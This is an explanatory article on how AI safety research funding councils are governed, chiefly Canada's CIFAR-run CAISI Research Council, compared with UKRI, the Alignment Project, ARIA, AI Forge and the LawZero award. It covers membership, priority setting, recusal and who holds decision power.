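# How research councils for AI safety are governed: membership, priorities and funding decisions

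## What a research council for AI safety is

A research council for AI safety is a standing group that advises a funder on which AI safety research to support, or makes that decision itself. Its members are usually a mix of academics and people from government and research institutes. Canada has had such a council since early 2025. When the federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, also the acronym of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation), it gave CIFAR C$27 million for part of the institute's research (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). CIFAR, a charity that organises and funds research, runs that programme with advice from an eleven-member council, listed in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project,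 a fund with more than £27 million from governments, companies and foundations. A board of expert advisers helps guide the fund's direction.

In Britain, "research council" usually means a larger body, a national funding agency such as the Medical Research Council. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees these agencies, has seven of them, according to its *Peer review panels*. Most scholarship on research councils concerns agencies of that size, so it applies only partly to a small advisory group.

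"AI safety research" has no settled boundary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) covers technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and leaves out research on AI policy. It sorts this work into four areas: measuring how likely and how severe harms are, building safety into a system before release, monitoring and correcting systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. CIFAR's call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), takes a broader view that includes sociotechnical research, meaning research on AI systems together with the people, laws and institutions around them. The Alignment Project has a narrower scope than both. It funds work on alignment, the problem of building AI that follows human intent and stays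 under human control.

These differences affect applicants such as political scientists who study which international bodies could oversee advanced AI, a topic that is central to CIFAR's call but not on the Singapore list.

### From a budget to a result

Public money reaches researchers through a chain of decisions. A government sets a budget and a purpose, and someone appoints the council's members. The council and its funder choose priorities. The funder then publishes a call for proposals, reviewers score the proposals, and the funder awards grants. The researchers later report their results.

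Priority setting is a funder's choice of which research questions to invite proposals on, and it happens before anyone reads a proposal. Peer review is the scoring of proposals by researchers who know the field. Reviewers often work anonymously. Under UKRI's *Funding assessment and decision making policy and principles*, the agency does not normally disclose who reviewed an application, so that reviewers can be frank, but it does publish the outcome.

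In an arm's-length arrangement, government sets the budget and broad purpose but takes no part in choosing individual projects. *Between policy and science* (Slipersæter, Lepori and Dinges, 2007) described research councils in these terms, as semi-independent agencies that can have close links to researchers.

Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision in which they have an interest. How far the member must withdraw varies. Under the *Conflicts of interest policy* of Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, a committee member who works in the lead applicant's department has no access to the application and leaves the meeting while the others discuss it. A member who is applying to the same scheme does not attend the meeting at all. Under UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*, which is looser, a panellist with a conflict might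 have limited access to the papers and might have to leave the room.

Suppose a sociologist at a Canadian university wants to study how fraudsters use cloned voices against older people, and she answers CIFAR's call of October 2025. The government set the budget and the purpose a year earlier, and CIFAR has appointed the council. Her idea fits the listed priority of synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound generated by AI systems. Without that priority, she could still have applied, because the call welcomes other topics, but she would more likely have written about something else. The call is open from 3 October to 14 November, so she has six weeks to find a computer scientist to work with and write a seven-page proposal. She may ask for up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Council members and outside experts score the proposal, with 35% of the marks for its potential effect on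 society and 15% for the applicants' excellence as researchers. If a council member works at her university, a rule like Wellcome's would keep that person from seeing the file. CIFAR expects to decide in January, and Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026) announces eight awards on 28 March. If she wins one, she owes CIFAR a report after the first year and another within 45 days of finishing, and she presents her findings to the council.

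A research council for AI safety settles much of what it will fund before applicants start writing, because its calls for proposals influence which projects researchers propose. Applicants see the scoring and complain about it, but reviewers can only rank the proposals they receive. Nobody keeps a record of the projects that researchers never proposed because no call invited them.

### Why use a council at all

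A ministry would struggle to pick research projects itself because officials often cannot tell a good proposal from a well-written one. Guston (1996), in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*, treated this as the central problem of science policy, which is how non-scientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided. Principal-agent theory comes from economics. A principal has money but lacks the skills for a task, and so delegates it to an agent who has them. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, described two problems that arise because the agent knows more than the principal. The principal may choose badly because it cannot see which candidates are able (adverse selection), and after it pays, it cannot be sure that the agent is doing its best (moral hazard).

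The members of a research council know who does good work and can notice what is missing from a progress report. The council also saves a ministry effort, since the ministry can deal with one body instead of hundreds of laboratories.

Researchers have the expertise to allocate funding, but nobody elected them to decide how public money is spent, and a question that interests a specialist may be of little use to anyone else. A council with both officials and researchers lets each group check the other. Officials who want a convenient project have to convince people who know whether the method is sound, and researchers who want to fund their own specialty have to explain to an official how the public would benefit.

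This balance is not automatic. Braun and Guston recount an argument from game theory that van der Meulen made in 1998. Government can trust researchers or monitor them, and researchers can comply with government's aims or pursue their own. If government trusts researchers, they gain by pursuing their own aims. That gives government a reason to monitor them, which gives them a reason to comply. Once they comply, monitoring wastes money, so government goes back to trusting them. In every combination, at least one side would do better by changing course. Van der Meulen thought the two sides could still settle into cooperation because they deal with each other for years. He named four things that help: a funding agency that balances the two sides, a shared interest in peer review, agreement on goals, and competition among researchers.

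A council can also come to favour either scientists or policy-makers. Braun and Guston wrote that scientists' interests seemed to capture research councils after the Second World War, and that political interests were increasingly doing so by 2003. Slipersæter and colleagues compared councils in Austria, Norway and Switzerland. They found that councils sometimes responded more to scientists than to policy-makers, and responded more to government policy where government had stronger control.

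These findings may not fully carry over to AI safety, for two reasons. First, the councils in these studies distribute public budgets themselves, whereas the Canadian council gives "advice and guidance" to CIFAR, which holds the money. That adds another stage of delegation at which intentions can get lost. Second, the claim that officials lack expertise is weaker in Britain than in most places. The UK AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. A government with that much in-house expertise needs outside advisers less for their knowledge and more to check its judgement.

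### What makes AI safety harder than most fields

AI safety research faces all four of the difficulties below. Other fields share some of them. Drug research, for example, depends on companies, and defence research has a government customer.

Few people know AI safety well, and those who do are the likely applicants, so a funder that wants the best judges and the best applicants must look for both in the same small group. By a rough estimate, about 1,100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which CIFAR's programme used as its first guide to priorities. He also founded Mila, one of the three national AI institutes with people on the Canadian council, sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and advises the Alignment Project. None of that is improper, and it would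 be odd to leave him out. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, counted 12 funded projects in the programme's first year and highlighted work at Mila and at the Vector Institute, which also has people on the council. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries for its first 60 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, but people who can judge such applications and have no stake in them are much harder to find than applicants.

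A government that funds AI safety research wants to use the results itself, whereas a ministry that pays for astronomy has no plans for the findings. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's stated goal is for governments to be ready to understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. It has no regulatory power; its role, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, is to fund research and inform policy. The Canadian government also wants Canadians to use AI and Canadian firms to sell it. Its June 2026 strategy pledged C$50 million for the institute and C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, as McLauchlan reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). The government therefore cares about what the research finds and how soon. Canada partly addresses this by splitting the work. The National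 Research Council, a federal research body, carries out projects that the government directs, on matters such as cybersecurity and national security, while researchers propose their own ideas through CIFAR.

Companies hold most of what the researchers need. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) pointed out that developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this secret. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Building a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while CIFAR's sociologist may spend at most a fifth of her project's costs, or C$14,000 a year, on computing. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, ease the problem somewhat, though the Singapore Consensus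 put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Companies also help fund research on a problem that some of their own products pose. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the fund's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

A council's list of priorities can go out of date quickly. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while CIFAR's awards came almost six months after its call opened, for projects that may run for two years. CIFAR had referred applicants to the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. A new edition came out in February 2026, after the deadline but before CIFAR announced the awards, and it no longer covered issues such as bias, privacy and copyright. The change disqualified nobody. Funders also change their plans. The UK AI Security Institute first promised a second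 round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, then closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

### Two trade-offs

A research council's independence conflicts with its accountability. In *Lasting tensions in research policy-making*, Braun (2003) described a basic paradox of funding policy: policy-makers want the greatest public benefit from research without violating the independence of scientists. A council that ministers cannot overrule can fund work that embarrasses them, but it can also fund its members' friends, and voters can do little about it. Tighter control makes favouritism harder, but it also makes embarrassing research less common. Political interference and favouritism are both greater risks than usual in AI safety, because the government itself uses the findings and council members and applicants know each other.

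Broadening a council's membership can reduce its technical expertise and slow its decisions. The argument for doing so is that AI systems affect people whom computer scientists seldom meet, and that a lawyer, a historian or someone subject to an automated decision may see a risk that a specialist overlooks. But if the number of seats is fixed, each one given to a generalist is unavailable to someone who can check a proof or an experiment. A wider range of views may also take longer to reconcile, which is a problem when the technology changes every month. Both drawbacks could turn out to be small, since outside reviewers can supply technical skill that a council lacks, and a funder may be slow for reasons unrelated to its council's membership. Adding members would cause little delay if most of the time between a call and its awards goes on contracts and paperwork, but more if it goes on getting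 a dozen busy people to agree.

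## What the council decides and what its funder keeps

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal ministry for industry and science, leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so it oversees both the National Research Council's government-directed projects and CIFAR's research programme. According to the institute, the government-directed projects include joint tests of AI models with other countries' institutes and guidance for developers.

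CIFAR's role dates from 12 November 2024, when the government announced the institute. In a press release, CIFAR (2024) said it would steer a C$27 million research stream with the three national AI institutes (Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton). A "Scientific Committee" would guide the work, with members from CIFAR, the three institutes and the National Research Council, and three more chosen through an open call. By December CIFAR had renamed this committee the CAISI Research Council. It is separate from the National Research Council and from CIFAR's existing Research Council, which advises CIFAR's president on research programmes in general, as CIFAR's *Shaping the future* (2024) explains.

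CIFAR describes the programme as independent. The November release gives ministers no part in choosing projects, which is the core of an arm's-length arrangement. But it also commits the stream to "support priorities identified by CAISI", an institute the ministry leads. So the ministry set the funding's amount and purpose and kept some say over topics, while CIFAR took charge of the grants.

### Who signs an award

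CIFAR described the council's powers inconsistently in a single announcement. In *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, Brooks (2024) wrote that the council would "advise and guide" CIFAR, but a few paragraphs later that it would meet in January 2025 and monthly after that to "set priorities and make funding decisions". When CIFAR named the members in February 2025, Brooks returned to the milder wording and described the council as "advising CIFAR on the delivery of the program". CIFAR's programme page also describes the council's role as advice and guidance. Under the October 2025 call, however, which the listings site Opportunity Desk reposted, the council evaluates proposals alongside external experts.

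These descriptions are compatible if the council makes the decisions and CIFAR formally approves them. Many charities work this way. The board is legally responsible for the money, so it keeps final authority even if it never uses it. But neither the founding release nor the December 2024 announcement names the person or body that signs an award. It is most likely CIFAR's president, who leads the organisation and reports to the board, or an executive acting for the president.

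The Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI), which pays for research equipment and buildings, is more exact than CIFAR. Its timetable for applicants, *2025 Innovation Fund*, shows who does what and when. Expert committees read proposals from March to June 2025, multidisciplinary committees compared them in September, a special committee met on 5 November, and the decision went to the board of directors on 2 December. CFI had more reason to be careful because it had up to C$425 million to give out, but CIFAR could supply the same information in a sentence.

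The missing sentence, on who makes the decision, matters most to rejected applicants. If the council decides, an applicant who complains to CIFAR is asking the funder to overrule a decision it delegated. If an executive decides, the council's scores are evidence that the executive may set aside, and the applicant can reasonably ask whether that happened. Who decides also matters for conflicts of interest, because members who "only advise" can be tempted to think that strict recusal rules don't apply to them.

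### The money that never reaches the council

Davidson reported that the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. That is an average of C$200,000 per project and about 9% of the C$27 million. The slow start is unsurprising, since the council first met in January and CIFAR announced the first grants in June. Early in 2026, CIFAR committed C$1 million to a global AI safety initiative and a little over C$1 million to the eight sociotechnical projects.

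Larger sums followed by other routes, including a C$50 million pledge to the Canadian AI Safety Institute in June 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the money is for tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research and evaluating AI models openly. The government set aside no share of the pledge for CIFAR. Some of the technical research could well go through CIFAR, but tracking risks and evaluating models look more like work the government already directs itself.

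The largest commitment went to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that is meant to monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions. Canada and Germany announced C$300 million in joint funding for LawZero at a conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026 (BetaKit, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Canada's share is C$150 million, according to the AI minister, Evan Solomon (Global News, *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*).

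The terms are looser than the headlines suggested, because the press release from the recipient, LawZero (2026), describes a commitment of "up to" C$300 million. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Solomon defended the spending partly on grounds of national capacity, saying that it would help Canada build AI "on Canadian terms". That is a reason to prefer a Canadian laboratory regardless of how a review panel would have judged its science.

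Ministers seem to have picked LawZero directly. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Solomon told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026, seven months before the award, that the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from the government or how much it hoped to raise in total. The report mentions no call for proposals, rival bids or outside review. Officials may have consulted experts privately, but promising support before the amount was known suggests that the government had already chosen LawZero.

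There is a fair case for the government funding LawZero directly rather than through the CIFAR council. A laboratory that wants more than 200 staff and its own computing cannot run on grants of C$70,000 a year, and few Canadian organisations could credibly ask for the sum it needs. Other funders had already backed LawZero, among them the Gates Foundation and donors who reportedly gave US$30 million at the start. The council would also have been in an awkward position to judge LawZero, which grew out of Mila, because Mila has people on the council. Direct funding also makes it clear who is accountable if the project fails, because a minister announced it and can be questioned about it in Parliament.

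The award to LawZero is open to criticism because nobody compared it with other options, at least in public. The C$150 million would pay for 750 projects at the average size of CIFAR's 2025 awards, though there might not be that many good ones. It could instead have given ten research groups C$15 million each, and a call for proposals would have shown whether ten suitable groups existed. In this one decision, the minister also awarded more than five times the C$27 million that CIFAR received as the council's entire original budget.

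### Four other ways to delegate

Funders elsewhere divide the same powers differently, so it helps to know who can start a grant, who can change it once work is under way, and who can stop it.

Parliament created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) through the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, so a minister who wanted to abolish it would need a new law. Ministers set its budget and can direct how it divides the money, but by convention, called the Haldane principle, they leave individual proposals to expert review. One of UKRI's agencies opens a call, a panel of researchers ranks the proposals, and the agency makes the final decision. The panel's formal position is therefore close to that of the CIFAR council. Unlike CIFAR, however, UKRI publishes the rules, and its panels mostly judge proposals, while the CIFAR council also helps to choose the topics.

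The Alignment Project is closer to government, because the UK AI Security Institute, which runs it, is part of a government department whose officials work on a minister's behalf. Canada joined as a co-funder in July 2025, when the Government of Canada (2025) announced grants of up to C$1.8 million each, access to computing, and venture capital from private investors for alignment companies. The announcement says that an advisory board will guide the project, and names Bengio and the computer scientists Zico Kolter and Shafi Goldwasser among its members. The CIFAR council's role is also described as guiding, but this board is further from funding decisions because the institute's own technical staff can judge proposals. A co-funder's greatest power is over its own contribution, which it can decline to renew or to spend on a project it dislikes. The UK institute can also shelve a funding round,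 as it did with the second round in 2026.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency for high-risk research, leaves most funding decisions to programme directors, whom it hires for a few years. Each director proposes a programme, ARIA's leadership approves it and its budget, and the director then picks the projects, shifts money between them and ends those that disappoint. The researcher David Dalrymple started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, in this way. It aimed to use mathematical models and proofs to give guarantees about what an AI system will do in safety-critical settings. Outside experts may review proposals, but the director need not follow their advice. Ministers have little control over individual projects, although the law that set up ARIA lets them issue directions on grounds of national security.

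A committee of specialists might never have agreed to bet £59 million on that approach, which many researchers doubt can work for the largest models. ARIA exists to make such bets. But the programme then depends on one appointment. If ARIA chooses a director with poor judgement, no colleague can outvote them, and applicants who disagree with the director's theory cannot apply elsewhere in the programme. Applicants do, however, always know who made the decision, which rejected applicants to CIFAR do not.

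### AI Forge

The newest of these arrangements is the US programme AI Forge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science, set it up in 2026. They work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme pays universities for research on interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The White House had asked for a programme on these three subjects in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

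DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) reports that eight leading AI developers met chief AI officers from more than fifteen US defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026 and agreed on the problems to be solved. The meeting led to a list of fifteen challenges, five in each of three areas, which DARPA intends to update every six months. One challenge asks for ways to trace an AI agent's failure back through a long series of steps without seeing inside the model. DARPA reasons that companies leave such problems alone because they bring no quick profit.

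The detailed procedure for AI Forge is much more centralised than the agencies' websites suggest. DARPA's *AI Forge* page says that a forum of industry, universities and government will "identify, fund, and manage" the research, and NSF's *AI Forge* page uses almost the same words. GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*.

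A non-profit, Riverside Research, sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the forum. It passes their proposals to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research informs the teams and negotiates a subcontract with each winner. The projects last twelve months and end with a demonstration to the Governing Council. A chart that DARPA's programme manager showed at a conference in August lists DARPA as the Governing Council's lead and NSF as its co-lead (Marge, 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*). The companies sit on a separate scientific advisory board and supply computing and access to their models.

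The AI Forge Governing Council is made up of funders, and it makes decisions that nobody describes as advice. The CIFAR council consists largely of researchers and people from research institutes, and there is no clear statement of who can overrule them.

Several rules that don't concern scientific quality affect who does the research, and some can eliminate a project before the Governing Council sees it. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. If two arrive, only the first valid one counts, so a large university with five good teams has to hold its own competition. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and other foreign participants need approval before the pitch stage. After selection, Riverside Research must approve subcontractors and later changes to the team.

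AI Forge offers larger sums than CIFAR. DARPA envisaged projects of US$750,000 to US$3 million or more in its request for information, which asked universities to register their interest. Nearly 130 did. The first cycle capped projects at US$1.5 million. AI Forge has a clear procedure, but there are no results yet by which to judge it. The first cycle has closed, and GovSignals still lists no active projects.

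The table compares the arrangements. Where a funder publishes no rule, the entry follows from who holds the money.

| Arrangement | Who can start a grant | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR programme | CIFAR, with its council | CIFAR | CIFAR formally; the council through its evaluation |
| LawZero award | Canadian and German governments | Each government, for its own share | Each government, for its own share |
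| UKRI | One of its funding agencies | The agency | The agency, usually after a low ranking from a panel |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with co-funders | The institute | The institute; a co-funder for its own money |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Programme director | Programme director | Programme director or ARIA's leadership; ministers on national security grounds |
| AI Forge | Governing Council | Riverside Research, for teams and subcontractors | Governing Council |

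### When advice amounts to a decision

An advisory council may strongly influence funding decisions even though its funder can ignore its advice. In principal-agent theory, a principal (here the funder) that knows less than its agent (the council) is badly placed to tell good advice from bad. The funder may therefore lack grounds to use its right to overrule the council.

The Canadian case is a chain of such relationships. Parliament grants money to the ministry, the ministry pays CIFAR, and CIFAR relies on the council, which relies partly on outside reviewers. CIFAR is therefore the ministry's agent and the council's principal. Aims can drift at each link without anyone acting in bad faith. The ministry wants findings that officials can act on. CIFAR also wants to build a community of researchers across Canada, and council members may care most about whether the science is good. A project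 that satisfies all three is easy to fund, so these differences matter more when a project satisfies only two.

Advice that a funder always follows has the same effect on outcomes as the legal power to decide. Suppose that CIFAR, choosing alone, would disagree with the council on a share *d* of decisions, and that it follows the council's advice in a share *f* of those disagreements. The council then changes the outcome in *d* × *f* of all decisions. If the two would disagree on half of the proposals and CIFAR always follows the advice, the council changes half of the outcomes, just as it would if it had the legal power to decide.

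A record of CIFAR following the council's advice does not prove that the council has influence. The share of recommendations that CIFAR appears to accept is 1 − *d* × (1 − *f*), where *d* is the share of proposals on which the two would disagree and *f* is the share of those disagreements in which CIFAR gives way. This share includes cases where they already agreed as well as those where CIFAR gives way. If they would disagree on 5% of proposals and CIFAR never gives way, CIFAR would appear to accept 95% of the council's advice, although the council had changed nothing. Measuring a council's power requires knowing what the funder would have done without it, which funders rarely write down.

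The council seems to have a large influence on CIFAR's funding decisions. CIFAR runs programmes in many fields and cannot keep specialists in each, so without the council it would probably rank AI safety proposals quite differently. CIFAR also has good reason to accept the council's recommendations. An executive who removed a recommended project would have to explain the choice to leading researchers, some of them from institutes that CIFAR depends on for its wider AI work. Funding a project the council had rejected would be harder still, because the executive would have to justify it without the support of the people best qualified to judge it.

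CIFAR may still influence the council's decisions, because it chose the two co-directors who chair the council and has its own people among the members. They can make CIFAR's wishes known before any vote, and members may drop a proposal that they expect CIFAR to dislike. CIFAR would then accept all of the council's advice because members had already adjusted it. When principals cannot check experts' work, they often control it by choosing the experts carefully and writing the terms of the task, while leaving individual judgements alone. CIFAR appointed the chairs, issued calls with fixed topics, budgets and criteria, and left the individual judgements to the council.

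It would help to settle the matter if CIFAR published how many of the council's recommendations it had rejected or altered, and whether it had ever declined to open a call that the council asked for. Davidson's account of the first year gives the number of projects and the total awarded, but not this information. The most plausible reading of the public information is that the council effectively decides which proposals win, within limits that CIFAR and the ministry set.

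Within those limits, the council's members matter a great deal to a sociologist who applies for C$140,000, but they influence only a small part of Canada's total spending on AI safety. The ministry has little reason to interfere with their choices, because doing so would cause a scandal over small sums and it can pay for a project it favours by another route. Rules that protect the council from ministers would not have changed the LawZero award, because ministers never needed the council's agreement.

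## Who gets a seat

A seat on a research council can come with a particular job, or the funder can fill it by nomination, open call or invitation. These routes differ mainly in who chooses the member. When the seat comes with a job, such as vice-president or chief scientist, the employer chooses the member by appointing someone to that job. With nomination, an outside body such as a government proposes someone, and the funder usually accepts. An open call lets people the funder has never heard of apply, though the funder still chooses among them. Invitation is the fastest route because the funder asks people it already trusts, but for the same reason it rarely brings in anyone the funder doesn't know.

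### How CIFAR filled its council

CIFAR's November 2024 plan gave seats to people from CIFAR and four partner organisations. Some of them would be institutional members, who sit on a council because of a post they hold. The open call was for three members at large, whom CIFAR would choose as individuals.

Recruitment was quick. CIFAR published its plan on 12 November and named the two co-directors on 12 December. Brooks reported that the open call closed four days later. Applicants therefore had at most five weeks to learn of the call and apply.

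Applicants only had to email CIFAR a CV and a statement of interest of no more than 250 words. The role involved monthly Zoom meetings and came with a small annual honorarium. People "from any discipline or sector" could apply, as long as they were active in what CIFAR called the Canadian AI ecosystem and had an interest and expertise in AI safety.

This light procedure spares busy people a long form, but it probably favours applicants CIFAR already knows. A 250-word statement is too short for a stranger to show good judgement, so its readers have to rely on the CV and on reputation. The small honorarium also suits people whose employers let them do such work in paid hours, as universities generally do. A self-employed consultant or an organiser at a small charity would give up a working day each month if preparation took that long. A union officer who has spent years bargaining over workplace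 surveillance software may know a lot about AI's harms but not think of herself as part of an AI ecosystem.

### The eleven members

In February 2025, Brooks announced eleven members, including the co-directors. The table sorts them by organisation and separates professors from officers (people in management posts).

| Organisation | Professors | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Institute | Nicolas Papernot (co-director), Sheila McIlraith | Deval Pandya |
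| Mila | Catherine Régis (co-director), Reihaneh Rabbany | Benjamin Prud'homme |
| Amii | Geoffrey Rockwell | Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac |
| University of British Columbia | Mathias Lécuyer | |
| CIFAR | | Elissa Strome |
| National Research Council | | Joel Martin |

Eight of the eleven members come from the three national AI institutes. CIFAR did not say which members are at large, but Lécuyer is the only person from outside the five organisations that already had places under the November plan. If CIFAR filled all three open seats, at least two went to people from those organisations. The open call was meant to widen the council, but it seems to have added only one university. It may have drawn few good applications from elsewhere, though CIFAR has not published how many it received.

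Four of the six professors are computer scientists: Papernot, McIlraith, Rabbany and Lécuyer. Régis is a law professor who works on health law and AI regulation. Rockwell, the one humanities scholar, studies video games, text analysis and the ethics of technology. Among the officers, Martin has a doctorate in computer science, Lefaivre Škopac has a background in business partnerships, and Prud'homme's post covers policy. The professors work in Toronto, Montreal, Edmonton and Vancouver, so none are based in Saskatchewan, Manitoba or the Atlantic provinces.

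This was a reasonable set of skills for CIFAR's first grants, which included technical work on AI models. It fits the October 2025 call less well, because that call was for sociotechnical research and none of the six professors was announced as a social scientist. Rabbany, who analyses data from online communities, comes closest. The sociologist who wants to interview older people about voice-cloning fraud would have a law professor and a philosopher of technology among her judges, but perhaps nobody who had run an interview study. CIFAR could fill that gap through its choice of outside experts.

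All of the six professors except Lécuyer are also Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, who hold research posts funded through CIFAR with federal money. The chairs programme is part of Canada's national AI strategy at CIFAR, which Strome directs. A professor with a chair has tenure or something close to it and is unlikely to lose the chair for disagreeing at a council meeting. But CIFAR is taking advice mostly from people it already supports, so council members are less likely to tell it that the whole programme is misconceived.

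CIFAR did not announce anyone as a representative of a company, a union, a civil society group or an Indigenous organisation. Régis told Research Money that the programme would stay in touch with Canada's AI industry through the three institutes, each of which has a team for working with firms. She described no similar channel for unions or for people harmed by automated decisions. Including members from such groups might or might not change what a council funds.

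Little public information exists about the membership after February 2025. By September of that year, CIFAR named only the co-directors on its programme page, and Davidson gave the same two names in January 2026. Pandya also appears to have stayed, since his Samara Centre biography, *Deval Pandya*, described him in August 2026 as serving on the CIFAR council. He sits on the board of the Samara Centre, a Canadian non-profit that works on democracy, so one member does have a tie to civil society, although he joined the council as an officer of Vector. An applicant in 2026 would have had to ask CIFAR whether the other eight members were still judging proposals.

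### Where business gets its seats

The federal government gives companies far more representation on its general AI advisory bodies. A vice-president of the technology consultancy CGI co-chairs one of them, the Advisory Council on AI, according to *Member biographies* from ISED, the federal industry ministry. The Logic reported that business representatives gained seats when the government renewed the council, while Strome and the heads of the three institutes stayed on.

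In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney assembled a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (BetaKit, 2026) lists its 13 members. They include Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance, but also a venture capitalist, the head of a pension investment fund, a McKinsey adviser and a former bank chief. The article identifies none of them as representing a union or a civil society group. The presence of investors makes sense because the council advises on the national AI strategy, whose aims include faster adoption of AI and building up Canadian firms.

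The CIFAR council looks independent of industry by comparison. That difference could also leave it isolated, because few of the people who advise the prime minister on AI policy also choose the safety research. Strome, who sits on both the CIFAR council and the Advisory Council on AI, is a useful link between them.

### Composition rules elsewhere

Other bodies' written membership rules make it easier to judge CIFAR's choices. Most of these bodies assess evidence or give advice and do not award grants.

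Governments nominate the members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, CIFAR's first guide to priorities. Invitations went to the 30 countries invited to the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and to the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list had names for 31 of the 33 places. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, the United States a lawyer from the Department of Commerce, Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, and Brazil a professor of computer science. Only four of the 31 are listed as professors or academics, and most of the rest are officials.

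When governments nominate panel members, each can choose someone it trusts, but nobody controls the mix of expertise. The panel could have ten lawyers and no one who has trained a model. That risk is tolerable here because the panel advises the chair and promotes the findings at home, but does not write the report.

The UN General Assembly created its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025, as reported in New India Abroad's *IIT Madras Prof B Ravindran appointed to UN AI panel*. Under the resolution, the secretary-general holds an open call and recommends candidates, and the General Assembly appoints members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

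CIFAR's council would fail the affiliation test if the national institutes counted as affiliations, because Vector and Mila have three members each. Three members make up 27% of an eleven-person council, whereas two make up 5% of a 40-person panel. A cap would be harder to meet in one country than across the world, but CIFAR could have met it with eleven members by giving one Vector seat and one Mila seat to people from universities outside the institutes.

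The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the European Commission's AI Office and national regulators. The panel can also alert the AI Office to a serious risk from a general-purpose model. The Commission may appoint up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. It selects them for their expertise and requires them to be independent of any company that provides AI systems. This independence matters because a member who worked for a developer could help decide whether a competitor gets investigated.

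The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees of outsiders that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform. Courts have struggled to apply this standard. In 1989 a consumer group challenged a federal committee on food microbiology that had members from the food industry but no consumer advocate. The appeals court rejected the challenge, with its three judges writing separate opinions. One of them thought the standard was too vague for a court to apply.

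The act also exempts committees made up entirely of federal employees, so an agency can avoid the balance rule by appointing no one from outside the government. AI Forge's Governing Council would be exempt if all its members work for DARPA, NSF or other federal agencies.

CIFAR's open call did not require a balanced membership. A rule as loose as the American one would probably have changed nothing, because CIFAR could have replied that its council's function is scientific and that its members are scientifically varied. A numerical limit like the UN's is cruder, but anyone with the membership list can check it.

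The Alignment Project invites its advisers. Its launch announcement, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, named Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, all computer scientists, in the main text. The notes at the end listed all seven advisers, adding Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research; Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University; and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. In June 2026, almost a year after the launch, the AI Security Institute still had "TBC" (to be confirmed) beside Levine's name.

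The advisers' endorsements on the Alignment Project's website show a weakness of choosing advisers by invitation. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praise the project, in almost identical words, for seeking provable guarantees. Both may be right, and it is reasonable for a funder to invite people who believe in its plan. But researchers who think such guarantees are unattainable for large models are less likely to be invited or to accept, whereas an open call would at least let them apply.

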